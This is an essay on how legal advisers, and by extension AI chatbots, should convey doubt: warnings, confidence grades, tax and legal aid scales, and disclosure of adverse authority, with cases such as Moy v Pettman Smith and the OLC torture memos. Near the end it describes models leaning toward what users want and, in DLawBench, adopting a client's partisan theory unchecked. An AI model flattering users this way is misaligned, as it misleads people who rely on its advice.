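On appeal, Lady Justice Asplin thought it "very unlikely" that the solicitors' reading was correct, though she made no final ruling on it because HMRC was not a party. Gatehouse Chambers' *Be Warned* (2018) lists the principles she drew from earlier cases. Solicitors must warn a client if there is a significant risk that their view is wrong. If a provision is clear, they very probably don't have to. A warning is more likely to be necessary if someone has already raised the contrary argument or litigation has begun. Asplin also refused to reduce the test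 to percentages or to ask only whether the arguments were finely balanced.

That refusal makes sense because the client's risk depends on how likely HMRC is to challenge the scheme as well as on the strength of the arguments. If a solicitor is 75% sure of a reading, the client has about a 25% chance of losing when HMRC is almost certain to challenge it, but only about a 1% chance when the chance of a challenge is one in twenty. Barker's scheme was aggressive and would have avoided a very large amount of tax, so Asplin thought any competent solicitor would have seen a real risk that HMRC would raise the point, even though nobody had done so by 1998. Under Roth's approach, solicitors who were 75% sure could have left out the specific warning and given only the general one.

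If solicitors decided when to warn by multiplying probabilities by the money at stake, they would have to warn rich clients about nearly everything. With £11.3 million at stake and an even chance of a challenge, a 1% chance of being wrong represents an average loss of £56,500, far more than it costs to write a sentence of warning. Asplin's principles avoid excessive warnings by exempting provisions whose meaning is clear.

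Two other English cases show that a solicitor can be negligent for failing to give a warning even when the advice itself wasn't negligent. In *Herrmann v Withers* (2012), as described by the law firm Mills & Reeve, solicitors misread a statute without being negligent, but were negligent for not saying that their reading was open to argument. In *Balogun v Boyes Sutton & Perry* (2017), a solicitor's reading of a sub-lease was probably correct, but the Court of Appeal still found him negligent for not warning the client that it could cause problems. Gatehouse Chambers explain that a client can lose money even when the advice is correct. If Barker had fought HMRC and won, he might still have had legal costs that he couldn't recover, and a specific warning would have led him to avoid the dispute.

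A test that marks a model's legal answers only as right or wrong would miss this kind of failure and give full marks to the advice in *Balogun*.

Asplin also rejected a comparison with medicine. British doctors must tell patients about the risks that would matter to them, whatever other doctors usually disclose. For solicitors, she held, the advice and its caveats are "one and the same", so the standard for both is what a reasonably competent solicitor would do. Connolly's argument about who bears the risk would give the client's own priorities more weight. But a solicitor can still fall short of Asplin's standard even if others missed the same point. Roth had been impressed that a series of tax specialists hadn't questioned the family clause, and Asplin replied that they had looked at the trust at different times and for different purposes. Similarly, the same answer from three chatbots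 gives a user little reassurance if none of them took the disputed clause into account.

### Readers who are not the client

Legal opinions also reach people who didn't ask for them. Andrew Thornhill KC, a senior tax barrister, advised the promoter of three film finance schemes that they were soundly based, and the promoter offered investors copies of his opinion on request. Howarth (2023) notes in *Tax Schemes and Tax Counsel* that an eminent barrister's endorsement is often important in tempting people to invest in such schemes. The investors later sued Thornhill, and in *McClean v Thornhill* (2023) the Court of Appeal held that he owed them no duty of care.

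Brick Court Chambers' *I owe him little duty, and less love* (2023), an account from the barristers' chambers that defended Thornhill, gives the reasons. Thornhill was known to be the promoter's adviser, and the promoter was on the other side of the deal from the investors. The promoter could sell only through authorised advisers, and it told investors in its documents to consult their own advisers. Each investor also had to sign a statement that they had relied only on their own tax advice.

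The court nevertheless criticised Thornhill for expressing his views too confidently, though it found the views themselves reasonable. It said he should have added that no two cases are the same, that no existing authority exactly covered the scheme, and that HMRC might therefore challenge it on each of three statutory tests. If he had owed the investors a duty, leaving this out would have breached it.

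The investors would have lost even then. They had argued that Thornhill should have warned them of a "significant risk of successful challenge". The court thought a much milder caveat would have been enough, and the investors couldn't show that it would have stopped them from investing. So a caveat can be too strong for the evidence, and a reasonable opinion doesn't need the same warning as a weak one.

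People who paste a chatbot's answer into an email create a similar problem, because the recipient sees the confident wording but not the question or the facts behind it. The protections in *McClean* mostly don't apply here, because Thornhill's readers were wealthy, had signed a statement about getting their own advice, and could afford it. The recipient of a forwarded answer about a divorce may have no other adviser, so a caveat is safer in the sentence it qualifies than in a notice elsewhere on the screen.

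### Defensive advice

The strongest judicial support for leaving doubts out comes from *Moy v Pettman Smith*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 2005. Mr Moy was suing a health authority over a failed ankle operation. His solicitors had missed a deadline for medical evidence, and his barrister, Miss Perry, had to ask the trial judge to admit it late. CMS's *Is the House of Lords closing the door on contributions* (2005) reports that the claim was worth more than £200,000 with the evidence and probably less than £100,000 without it, and that the health authority offered £150,000 on the morning of the trial.

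Perry put the chance of getting the evidence admitted at 50%. She thought that if the judge refused, Moy could recover the shortfall by suing his solicitors. She advised him to reject the offer and told him she was hopeful about the evidence, but she did not tell him the 50% figure or the rest of her reasoning. The judge then expressed doubts about admitting the evidence, the health authority returned to an earlier offer of £120,000, and Moy accepted it on her advice.

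The Court of Appeal found Perry's assessment reasonable but held that she was negligent for not telling Moy that the chance was about 50%. The House of Lords unanimously reversed the decision. According to one passage in *Moy v Pettman Smith (a firm) and another*, what matters is "the substance of the advice, not the precise wording used to convey it". Baroness Hale said that "the client pays for the advocate's opinion, not her doubts". Lord Carswell feared that a duty to explain everything would push barristers into "defensive advocacy", in which they advise to protect themselves rather than to serve the client's interests.

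That worry is reasonable, because warnings do protect lawyers. Exchange Chambers' *Settlement Advice and the Limits of Professional Negligence* describes *Fassone v Hugh James* (2026), in which solicitors had consistently told a client that his claim faced serious difficulties and had warned him about settling for too little. He later sued them and lost. Such results give lawyers a reason to add warnings even when the client doesn't need them. They don't show whether liability makes lawyers' confidence more accurate overall.

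But *Moy* is a poor example of a doubt that the client didn't need to hear about. An even chance of £200,000 or £100,000 is worth £150,000 on average, which is what the health authority had offered. The possible claim against the solicitors was a reason to go on, although the cost and strain of a second lawsuit favoured settling. When a choice is that close, the client's attitude to risk can reasonably decide it, but a client who hears only "hopeful" can't tell whether the chance is 50% or 80%. CMS make much the same criticism, pointing out that a client might accept a 70% chance and refuse a 50% one.

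A few months earlier, in *Chester v Afshar*, the same court had ruled for a patient whose surgeon hadn't warned her of a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage. Willis (2005), in *Mike Willis explains why barristers can keep their reasoning quiet*, reports that the judges acknowledged the stricter standard for doctors but thought that making advocates spell out their reasoning would be too burdensome.

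The best defence of *Moy* is that Perry had to advise on a difficult problem the solicitors had created, with an offer that would expire when the trial began. CMS think that solicitors will almost always have to explain the risks of their advice, and *Levicom v Linklaters* supports this view. Solicitors Journal's *Cutting a fine line* recounts that the Court of Appeal criticised a large law firm in that case for giving bullish advice without much analysis and without qualifying it where there was plainly uncertainty. A chatbot is rarely under Perry's time pressure, and it can add a sentence about the main doubt in a second or two.

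### When a model's answer needs a warning

Apart from *Davis*, these cases are broadly consistent with a test that has three conditions. An adviser who gives a firm answer on a point of law should add a specific warning when

- the contrary view is strong enough that a careful lawyer would take it seriously;
- the client stands to lose something substantial if that view prevails; and
- someone is reasonably likely to raise it.

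No court has set these conditions out as a checklist, and Asplin stressed that the question depends heavily on the facts. The conditions also interact. High stakes and a near-certain challenge can justify a warning about a contrary view with well under an even chance of being right, as in *Barker*, but not about a view with almost no support. Crosby's client had a lot to lose, and the newspaper had strong reason to raise the point, but the law was strongly on his side.

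Suppose the Utah wife tells a chatbot that she is about to sign a settlement giving her husband all his unvested options. It replies that Utah courts treat such options as marital property and that she should refuse to sign. This answer needs a warning because Utah law is unsettled on the point and her husband has a respectable argument, which his lawyer is almost certain to raise. She could lose her whole share of the options and also have to pay for a trial.

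The answer should do more than give her a general reminder to consult a lawyer. It should tell her that Utah's appeal courts haven't decided whether unvested options count, that the 1982 pension ruling helps her and the basketball ruling helps her husband, and that she could get nothing from the options if a judge follows the basketball ruling. It can still say that she has the better argument. With that information, she could ask for part of the options' value instead of rejecting the settlement outright.

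Now suppose she lives in Indiana, and the chatbot tells her that options her husband would forfeit by leaving his job are not marital property. She has just as much at stake, but the point is settled in Indiana, so the answer needs no warning that the law is unsettled. The chatbot should still check that her husband would forfeit the options, since that is a missing fact rather than a doubt about the law. It should also search for recent developments, because a pending case in the state's highest court could change the answer, as in the Florida case about the pending question.

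Requiring the warning to be specific helps prevent defensive advice. A model can attach "this may be wrong" to both answers without drawing on either state's law. To write a specific caveat for Indiana, it would have to name a serious contrary argument under Indiana law. If it can't find one, that is a good reason to leave the caveat out.

The stakes of a question are harder for a model to judge than for a lawyer. A lawyer knows whether the client is about to sign a settlement, but a model could get the same question from a law student and from someone about to sign one. The model can ask what the answer is for. If it doesn't, it should probably assume that someone may act on the answer and say that the point is unsettled, since a student can read the extra sentence in a few seconds.

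## Grades of confidence in written legal opinions

American tax lawyers write graded opinions, which use a fixed scale of confidence words to show roughly how likely the advice is to be right. A client with a "should" opinion knows that it is weaker than a "will" opinion and stronger than a "more likely than not" opinion, even if nobody mentions a number. Calling a point unsettled doesn't give the client this information, and a vague word like Miss Perry's "hopeful" gives little of it.

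### The tax scale

Rothman (2011), in *Tax Opinion Practice*, describes seven grades and guesses at a percentage for most of them. Fore (2019), in *A Court Would Likely (60–75%) Find*, compares those guesses with three other published sets. The table shows the range of percentages across all four sets, the source of each grade's definition, and the grade's effect on the usual penalty for underpaying income tax.

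| Grade | Source of the definition | Practitioners' estimates | Protection from the usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | Custom | From above 80% to 99.9% | Nothing beyond "substantial authority" |
| Should | Custom | 70–80%, or above 67% | Nothing beyond "substantial authority" |
| More likely than not | Regulation | Above 50% | Nothing beyond "substantial authority" |
| Substantial authority | Regulation, in words only | 35–40%, or above 40% | Full |
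| Realistic possibility of success | Lapsed regulation | About 33% | Only as a "reasonable basis" |
| Reasonable basis | Regulation, in words only | From 5–10% to 20–30% | Full, if the taxpayer discloses the position |
| Not frivolous | Lapsed regulation | Above 10%, or no estimate | None |

Only "more likely than not" has an official number today. Under eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax*, a US tax regulation, it means a greater than 50% likelihood that the position would be upheld. "Substantial authority" requires only that the legal authorities supporting the position be substantial in relation to those against it. Tax officials once defined "realistic possibility of success" as roughly one chance in three, but they have withdrawn that rule. According to The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions*, accountants' professional standards still use the phrase.

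The estimates agree fairly well in the middle of the scale and much less at the ends. A "will" opinion would be wrong one time in five if the word means 80%, but one time in a thousand if it means 99.9%. The estimates also describe what the words mean, not how often opinions at each grade proved right. Rothman offers his as what a large group of tax lawyers might say if forced to give numbers. He doubts that probability means much here, because nobody can run the same case many times. That objection seems too strong, since a lawyer's record can be checked across many different questions that got the same grade. In practice, such checks are difficult because most positions never reach a judge.

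Suppose a taxpayer owes $150,000 but reports only $100,000 because of a deduction that a court later rejects. She has to pay the missing $50,000 plus interest, regardless of what her lawyer told her. Because the shortfall is more than 10% of the correct tax, she also faces a 20% penalty, or $10,000. She avoids the penalty if there was substantial authority for the deduction, or if there was a reasonable basis for it and she disclosed it properly. Otherwise, she has to show reasonable cause and good faith to avoid it. A "will" or "should" opinion doesn't give her a separate exemption. Clients pay for these opinions because they want reassurance or because a merger contract requires one.

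The rules are stricter for transactions that taxpayers must report to the government because they have features of tax avoidance. Promoters have abused graded opinions in this area. Under the statute reproduced by OpenJurist, taxpayers can get relief from the penalty on these transactions only if they disclosed the transaction, had substantial authority for its tax treatment, and reasonably believed that the treatment was more likely than not correct.

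By the usual estimates, a tax position with "substantial authority" will probably lose, though most people outside the field would take the phrase as an endorsement. Both sides of a question can have substantial authority at once. The taxpayer's own belief is irrelevant, and lawyers' opinions don't count as authority, although the statutes and cases behind them do. A chatbot that told a user there was "substantial authority" for a deduction could be using the term correctly and still mislead the user badly.

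The chance of escaping an audit does not count toward substantial authority or a reasonable basis. If the tax authorities audited one return in fifty, a position with a 10% chance on its merits would go through about 98% of the time. If that figure counted, nearly every bad argument would qualify for a "will" opinion. The English court in *Barker* considered how likely a challenge was, but it was deciding whether the client needed a warning. A client may want to know both how strong a position is and how likely a challenge is, but an adviser who combines them into one figure hides the weakness of the position.

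Even "more likely than not" is imprecise. Some practitioners reason that one of two answers must always be more likely, so a lawyer can always write such an opinion for one side or the other. Rothman leans toward the view that some questions are too close to call, and that the honest answer is then "I just don't know".

He also describes a transaction with three possible legal characterizations, which the lawyer thinks are 30%, 30% and 40% likely. The third is the most likely, but it is still probably wrong, so the lawyer can't give a "more likely than not" opinion on any of them. A language model would make a mistake that a careful tax lawyer avoids if it called its best answer "probably right" only because the alternatives were less likely.

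### Borderline and unclear cases

The legal aid system in England and Wales has a separate category for when a lawyer doesn't know a case's chance of success. Legal aid pays for lawyers for people who can't afford them, and an official, the Director of Legal Aid Casework, has to rate each applicant's chance of success. *The Civil Legal Aid (Merits Criteria) Regulations 2013* (2013) set five categories with percentages: "very good" (80% or more), "good" (60% to 80%), "moderate" (50% to 60%), "marginal" (45% to 50%) and "poor" (below 45%). They were still in use in July 2026, when the *Table of Delegated Functions Merits Criteria* (2026) listed who could apply them.

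The other two categories have no number. A case is "unclear" if identifiable investigations should make a reliable estimate possible. It is "borderline" if disputes over law, facts or expert evidence make it impossible to say whether the chance of success is at least 50% or to call the case marginal or poor. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Lord Chancellor guidance under section 4 of LASPO* (2025), a borderline case may stay uncertain until the final hearing.

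Funding depends on these categories. In an unclear case, the applicant may get money for an investigation if the work needed is substantial and the case looks likely to qualify afterwards. Full representation generally requires at least a moderate chance of success. A borderline or marginal case qualifies only if it has significant wider public interest or is of overwhelming importance to the applicant, for example because it concerns liberty or imminent homelessness.

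The numbers also affect how much a claim must be worth. If an ordinary claim for money would cost £20,000 to run, the likely damages must exceed £20,000 when the prospects are very good, £40,000 when good and £80,000 when moderate.

Just as tax advisers must ignore the chance of an audit, the Director must ignore the chance of a settlement when rating a case's prospects. The guidance also requires the Director to assess all the hurdles in a case together. If an applicant has to win two independent points and has a 70% chance on each, the overall chance is 49%, so the case is marginal even though each point alone looks good. Lawyers and models can both miss this if they attach a confidence word to each step without multiplying the probabilities.

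In January 2014 the government removed borderline cases from the general rule for full representation. Collins (2015), in *IS v The Director of Legal Aid Casework & Anor*, called this "somewhat curious", because a lawyer might make the difference in a borderline case. He held that requiring an even chance of success was unreasonable and, according to the law reporter ICLR, also found the method of rating prospects unsatisfactory. The Court of Appeal overturned his decision in 2016, but that July the government made some borderline cases eligible again and added the "marginal" category.

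His doubts about the method are understandable, because few lawyers can reliably tell a 49% case from a 51% one, yet that difference can decide whether an applicant gets a lawyer. The split between borderline and unclear cases is more useful, because it shows whether finding more facts could resolve the doubt. If these rules applied to the Utah wife, her case would be unclear until someone found out why the employer granted the options. After that, a lawyer who put her chances at 60% would call the case good, and one who couldn't choose between the pension and basketball rulings would call it borderline.

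A model could use the same split, although it could also avoid being scored by answering "borderline". A tester could count that answer as an abstention and check how often better-informed lawyers could give an estimate on the same questions.

### What readers hear

A fixed scale works best when the writer and the reader both know it. Most clients have never seen one, and most lawyers outside tax use ordinary words instead. Fore counted the confidence words in guides to legal writing and found "probably" in 13 of them and "likely" in seven. He reviewed research from other fields on what such words mean to people but ran no experiment.

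People, including experts, disagree widely about what probability words mean. In one study, financial analysts gave "unlikely" values from 5% to 45%. In another, Israeli forecasters gave the Hebrew word for "likely" values from 42% to 81%. The stakes also change the meaning. More than half of the jurors in one survey said a hypothetical sexual offender with a 1% chance of reoffending was "likely" to reoffend, perhaps because the harm would be so serious.

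Official definitions help less than one might hope. European guidelines on medicines once used "common" for side effects in 1–10% of patients, but people in one study took it to mean 45%. Readers of reports by the UN's climate panel misjudged its confidence words even when they had the panel's conversion table. Fore therefore recommends putting the numbers right beside the word, as in "It is likely (a 60–75% probability) that a court would find", and proposes this vocabulary:

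| Chance of the outcome | Wording |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Almost no chance |
| 10% to 20% | Very unlikely (or very improbable) |
| 20% to 50% | Unlikely (or improbable) |
| 50% to 60% | More likely than not |
| 60% to 75% | Likely (or probable) |
| 75% to 90% | Very likely (or very probable) |
| Over 90% | Almost certain |

He left out "should" because it can sound like a view about what the law ought to be, and "good chance" because it mixes probability with how desirable the outcome is.

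"Unlikely" is the weakest part of the scale because it covers chances of up to 50%, though Fore expects readers to take it as closer to 20–30%. A client with a 45% chance of winning $100,000 could drop a valuable claim after hearing that success was unlikely, and seeing the printed range would do little to prevent that. A tax lawyer might describe nearly the same odds as "substantial authority", which gives the opposite impression.

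"Almost no chance" has a similar problem, because it covers both one in ten and one in a million. Fore also had little research on lawyers and clients, so his ranges are best guesses drawn from medicine, intelligence and climate science. He calls for studies to test them in legal advice.

Printing the number alone would avoid most of these difficulties. Many lawyers dislike doing so, and their profession's policy on answering auditors discourages it. Fore gives better reasons for keeping the words. Many people struggle with percentages, and a figure like 63% suggests more precision than a legal judgment has. A model can easily give both a rounded figure and a word. For the Utah wife, it should include the figure, since 60% is exactly the boundary between "more likely than not" and "likely".

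### A probability of what?

A percentage in a legal opinion can mean at least two things. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*, defined law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On that view, 60% for the Utah wife is a forecast that about sixty of every hundred cases like hers would succeed.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases generally have a right answer. A judge looks for it by working out which principles best fit and justify the existing law, and may get it wrong. Dworkin didn't use percentages, but on his view a lawyer could be 60% confident that the options really are marital property under Utah law, whatever a particular judge decides.

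These two probabilities can differ. Suppose the lawyer is 75% sure that the wife's reading is correct, and thinks a judge would accept it 70% of the time if it is correct and 30% of the time if it isn't. The wife's chance of winning is then 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 60%. An opinion that gave only one of these figures could be accurate about one probability and misleading about the other.

Legal opinions do not all predict the same thing. The legal aid rules call for a forecast of the result at a final hearing. Rothman also thinks that a tax client needs a prediction of the chances of winning under the law as it exists. But Fore quotes another tax specialist who says that opinions assume "a hypothetical perfect judge" who has all the facts and applies the law properly. Predicting what that judge would decide is close to asking Dworkin's question.

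In *Crosby v. Jones*, the Florida lawyer Crosby was right about the law, but his client still lost. If a model had given Crosby's answer, a test that used the result of the client's case as its answer key would have marked it wrong, even though the answer was legally correct.

A tester could grade forecasts by collecting disputes decided after a model's training data ended, naming the court and asking for the probability that each side wins. The tester could then compute the Brier score as usual. If the model gives the Utah wife 60% and she loses, it scores 0.36, compared with 0.25 for an answer of 50%, so the penalty for one bad result is small. The sample would be skewed because it leaves out disputes that settled. A model could also score well by learning which litigants judges tend to favor, which is useful for forecasting but isn't legal interpretation.

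Marking for correctness requires a different answer key, because a court's decision is good evidence of the right answer but can't be conclusive. A tester would need a panel of lawyers to assess the reasoning. If the panel split six to four, failing a model for giving the minority's answer would make little sense. The panel could still mark the model down for leaving out the main contrary ruling or for calling the point settled, much as in the Indian contract-law test in Case 51.

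H. L. A. Hart disagreed with Dworkin and held that judges have to make new law where the existing rules don't settle a case. If Hart is right, Utah may not yet have a correct answer for the 75% to refer to, but a forecast of the ruling still makes sense. That is a reason to use the forecast by default when the law is unsettled.

A client deciding whether to settle needs a forecast of what the court will do. Someone filling in a tax return, however, is legally required to report the tax they owe rather than the tax they are likely to end up paying. This is probably the best justification for leaving the chance of an audit out of the grades. A model can avoid ambiguity by writing "a Utah trial judge would probably hold" for a forecast and "the better reading is" for an interpretation.

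### Do models' confidence words mean anything?

A model's "probably" may not match its own uncertainty, or the reader may take it to mean something different. Liu, Yona and colleagues studied the first problem in *MetaFaith* (2025). They estimated a model's internal uncertainty by asking it the same question repeatedly and measuring how consistent its answers were, then compared this with how decisively it worded its answer. If a model gives the same answer in 12 of 20 attempts, for example, its wording should suggest about 60% confidence.

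The models largely failed this test. Prompting them to express uncertainty helped only slightly, and some existing methods for matching confidence to accuracy made their wording a worse guide to their internal uncertainty. Instructions based on how people reflect on their own thinking worked much better, improving the match between wording and internal uncertainty by up to 61%. Human raters preferred the resulting answers to the originals 83% of the time.

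A model can pass this test without being calibrated, because it passes if it gives the same wrong answer in all 20 attempts and sounds certain. This could easily happen in law, where a model that had no information about the Indian Supreme Court's recall of its 2022 judgment might repeat the old rule every time. The method is better at detecting a model that switches between two answers but states one of them with certainty.

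In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao and colleagues collected a large set of hedging expressions and had people rate how confident each one sounded. They used the ratings to build a tool that converts a model's hedges into confidence scores. Most of the models they tested were poor at using hedges to show which answers were reliable. With carefully designed prompts, though, hedges became competitive with other ways of estimating confidence.

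This is encouraging, since users rarely see anything but the words. But a score based on average ratings doesn't show the disagreement among readers that Fore describes. If half of them read "likely" as 55% and half as 85%, the average of 70% matches neither group's reading. Both papers also predate the models of late 2026 and mostly concern questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence about how today's models describe unsettled law.

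A developer could give a model Fore's scale and have it print the range beside each word. That would remove most of the ambiguity, but the estimates could still be wrong. If a model labels 100 answers "likely (60–75%)" and only 45 are right, it is overconfident by at least 15 percentage points. The printed range lets a tester show this, because the developer can no longer claim that "likely" meant 45%.

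For the Utah wife, a good answer might be: "I think there's about a 60% chance that a Utah trial judge would count the options as marital property. No appellate court there has decided the point, and my estimate could change once you find out why the employer granted the options."

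## Candour about contrary authority

A client who is told she has a 60% chance of winning still needs the adverse authority to know what could defeat her. Adverse authority is any statute or decision that counts against her position. American lawyers have separate rules on disclosing it to judges and to clients. The duty to judges is more precise but much narrower than the duty to clients.

### What an advocate must tell the court

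The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model conduct rules that nearly every state has adopted in some form. ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* quotes Rule 3.3(a)(2), which requires a lawyer to tell the court about legal authority from "the controlling jurisdiction" if the lawyer knows it is "directly adverse" to the client's position and opposing counsel hasn't disclosed it.

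Suppose the wife with the stock-option claim lives in Indiana. Her lawyer knows of the 1995 ruling that options like her husband's aren't marital property, but the husband's lawyer has missed it. Her lawyer has to tell the trial judge, even though the ruling will probably defeat her claim. Small changes to the facts remove the duty:

- If the husband's lawyer has already cited the ruling, her lawyer can stay silent about it.
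- If her lawyer never found the ruling, there is no breach, because the rule covers only what a lawyer knows. Missing it may still be incompetent. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) draws the same line for citations that an AI tool has invented: filing one unawares is a failure of competence, and it becomes a breach of candour if the lawyer learns the truth and still relies on it.
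- If the couple live in Utah, her lawyer can leave out Indiana's rule altogether, because Utah judges don't have to follow it.
- If the case reaches the Indiana Supreme Court, the duty may lapse, because that court can depart from the rulings of the appeals court below it. An opinion of the North Carolina State Bar limits the duty to authority that is controlling for the particular tribunal.

Lawyers can argue most about the phrase "directly adverse", since almost any earlier case differs from the present one in some way. The Tennessee Bar Association (2018) points to a broad test that the ABA set out in 1949, which included whether a judge might feel misled by the lawyer's silence. *The FBA Ethics Minute* (Federal Bar Association) describes a case in which lawyers left out an appellate decision because they thought they could distinguish it, or show that it didn't fit their facts. The judge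 rejected that approach. The case settled at once, the lawyers' firm paid part of the settlement, and the judge considered that payment, the lawyers' apology and their embarrassment punishment enough. The lawyers would have done better to cite the decision and then distinguish it.

The Tennessee Bar Association says many lawyers don't know the rule on disclosing contrary authority or ignore it. The Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Ethics Question of the Month May 2020* (2020) asked which adverse cases a lawyer had to disclose, and 33% of 103 responses were right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The Colorado Bar Association (2018) complains that lawyers misstate the law "with alarming frequency", for example by citing reversed decisions or quoting dissents without saying so. A model that learned to write briefs from real ones would have picked up some of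 these habits.

English barristers must take reasonable steps to put all relevant decisions and legislation before the court, including those that hurt their client's case. According to their handbook, this is particularly important when the other side has no lawyer.

### Who supplies the other side

An advocate who meets this duty can otherwise be one-sided. The official comment on Rule 3.3, as published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, says that an advocate need not give a "disinterested exposition of the law". Rule 3.1 permits any argument with a basis in law and fact that isn't frivolous, including a good-faith argument for changing the law, so the wife's Indiana lawyer could disclose the 1995 ruling and ask a higher court to reject it.

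Advocates can safely sound certain because an opponent argues back and a judge hears both sides before deciding. The rules require more candour when that protection is weak. The English handbook's remark about opponents without lawyers is one example. Another is Rule 3.3(d), which requires an American lawyer who appears before a judge without the other side present to disclose all the material facts, including those that hurt the lawyer's own case.

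An adviser usually speaks to the client alone. Rule 2.1 requires independent judgment and candid advice, with no exception for authority from other states or for points that someone else might raise. The Utah wife's advocate in court could leave out the Indiana rulings that rejected claims like hers, but her adviser should tell her about them because a Utah judge might find them persuasive.

A chatbot answering her question is in the adviser's position, because nobody argues against its answer and no judge reads it before she acts on it. She could ask a second chatbot to argue her husband's side, but she would think to do that only if she already suspected he had a case.

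### The interrogation memoranda

The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the US Justice Department, tells the President and federal agencies what the law allows. In April 2002, after the capture of Abu Zubaydah, a suspected senior member of al-Qaeda, the CIA asked the office how the federal statute against torture limited interrogations. On 1 August the head of the office, Jay Bybee, signed two memoranda that he and his deputy, John Yoo, had worked on. One read the statute narrowly and argued that it did not apply to interrogations the President ordered as Commander in Chief. The other approved specific techniques for Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding.

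The memo on the statute omitted *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the best-known authority against a wartime president's claim to override Congress. In that 1952 case, the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War. The memo also relied on a European Court of Human Rights ruling that certain interrogation methods were not torture, but left out that four of the seventeen judges had dissented.

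The department's ethics office investigated for almost five years. In July 2009 it concluded that Yoo had intentionally violated a duty to give "thorough, objective, and candid legal advice", and that Bybee had done so recklessly. It did not base this finding on whether the memos reached the right answer. The office's early drafts had listed signs of a breach, including exaggerating helpful authority and ignoring adverse authority or discussing it unfairly.

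David Margolis, the official who reviewed the ethics office's findings of misconduct, refused to adopt them. In *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (Margolis, 2010), he explained that the office could find misconduct only if a lawyer had violated a known and unambiguous obligation. He thought it had not identified one. It had drawn its standard partly from statements of good practice written in 2004 and 2005, after the memos, and had changed the standard between drafts. He accepted that Rule 2.1 requires candour, but found it "not at all clear" that lawyers must pass on every argument they have considered and rejected. He also found no case in which a lawyer without a conflict of interest had broken that rule.

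Margolis found that both men had shown poor judgment in the memos by "overstating the certainty of their conclusions and underexposing countervailing arguments".

His decision therefore concerns the minimum standard lawyers must meet to avoid punishment, and a developer deciding how a model should answer can aim higher. Naming the leading decision on the other side is also much less work than passing on every rejected argument, and it would have answered much of the criticism.

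Margolis gave some weight to the memos' small, secret audience and to the fear of another terrorist attack. The secrecy seems to me a reason to disclose more. No opposing lawyer would see the advice and few colleagues were allowed to read it, so if the authors left out the other side, hardly anyone could supply it. Patrick Philbin, a colleague who reviewed the memo on the statute, was reluctant to put such disagreements in a written opinion, but even he told investigators that he would want the Attorney General to know of any significant ones.

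Jack Goldsmith, who later led the office and withdrew another of its interrogation memos, told investigators that people disagreed about the office's role. Some thought it should give neutral advice like a court's, and others thought it should tell a client what he could get away with and at what risk. The choice affects the tone of the advice more than whether it should include adverse authority, because a neutral judge has to weigh that authority and a client taking a risk needs to know about it.

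The investigators also disagreed about Yoo's motives. The ethics office thought he had wanted to accommodate the CIA. Margolis called it "a close question" but thought Yoo sincerely held an extreme view of presidential power. A model's answer can be one-sided for similar reasons. The model may lean towards what the user wants, or it may have learned one view of the law in training and give that view to everyone. Training a model not to flatter users would address only the first problem, while requiring it to name the best contrary authority would help with both.

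### A confidence level or a source

Suppose the memo on the statute had given its conclusion a 70% chance of being right. The CIA's lawyers would have known to be careful, but not which part of the argument was weak. They also couldn't have tested the 70%, since calibration can be measured only over many answers. If the memo had instead kept its firm tone and named *Youngstown* as the strongest authority against it, they could have checked this single answer by reading the decision and forming their own view.

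But citing a source doesn't show how strong the contrary view is. A lay reader who learns that some European judges dissented might think the court was almost evenly split. The reader also can't tell whether the writer has left out a better source than the one disclosed. And a real source may not support the claim attached to it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a court filing that gave the correct citation for a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but attributed to it a quotation that appears nowhere in the case. Such errors are harder to detect than invented cases.

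A good answer needs both the number and the source, so that the reader knows how much doubt there is and why. A model could tell the Utah wife that she has about a 60% chance and that the strongest ruling against her is the 1992 decision on the basketball player's future pay. She could then take that ruling to a lawyer and ask whether it covers stock options.

### When the user asks for a brief

If the wife asks a model to draft her brief, the text can be as firm as any advocate's, because its readers will be a judge and her husband's lawyer. But she has only the model to advise her, so it should also write her a separate, candid note, even if she doesn't ask for one.

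*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes a useful standard for briefs. Under it, a good-faith argument can be acceptable even if it loses, provided that it states current law accurately, presents any proposed change as an argument and discloses contrary authority. "This court should treat unvested options like pensions" meets the first two conditions. "Utah law treats unvested options as marital property" sounds equally sure but does not meet them.

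Their last condition isn't limited to controlling authority, so it goes further than Rule 3.3(a)(2). That seems too strict for the brief itself. The wife or her lawyer may have good tactical reasons to leave out Indiana's rule, and the model shouldn't make that choice for them. The note should tell her about Indiana and identify any ruling that a lawyer would have to disclose. A drafting tool may not learn to look for such rulings if its developers optimise it for benchmarks like *BriefMe* (2025), which tests whether a system can find precedents that support a claim.

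### Do models volunteer the other side?

There is little direct evidence on whether language models volunteer contrary authority. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on the legal publisher Thomson Reuters' own model, compares that model with others on ten sets of legal tests, from summarising documents to deep research, but its main results include no separate score for volunteering contrary authority. Researchers could test this directly by asking a model for a short paragraph for a brief that rests on an overruled case, meaning one whose rule a later court has rejected, and separately asking it for advice on the same point. Comparing the two answers would show whether a model that warns a client about the overruling leaves it out when drafting for an advocate.

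Models may sometimes fail to warn of adverse authority because they don't recognise it, so a tester would have to check for that separately. One way is to give a model the overruling opinion and ask which case it overruled, as *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) describes.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that models adopt a client's view of a dispute. It tested 26 models on 461 Chinese and American cases. Each model interviewed a simulated client, who gave a partisan account, and then wrote a legal memo. A panel of other models compared the memo with what the court had found. The top model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.56 out of 1 for legal reasoning. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the relevant facts and made no unsupported claims. But it scored zero on the legal issues because it followed the client's theory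 of underpaid wages without first checking whether any contract or policy provided for the bonus.

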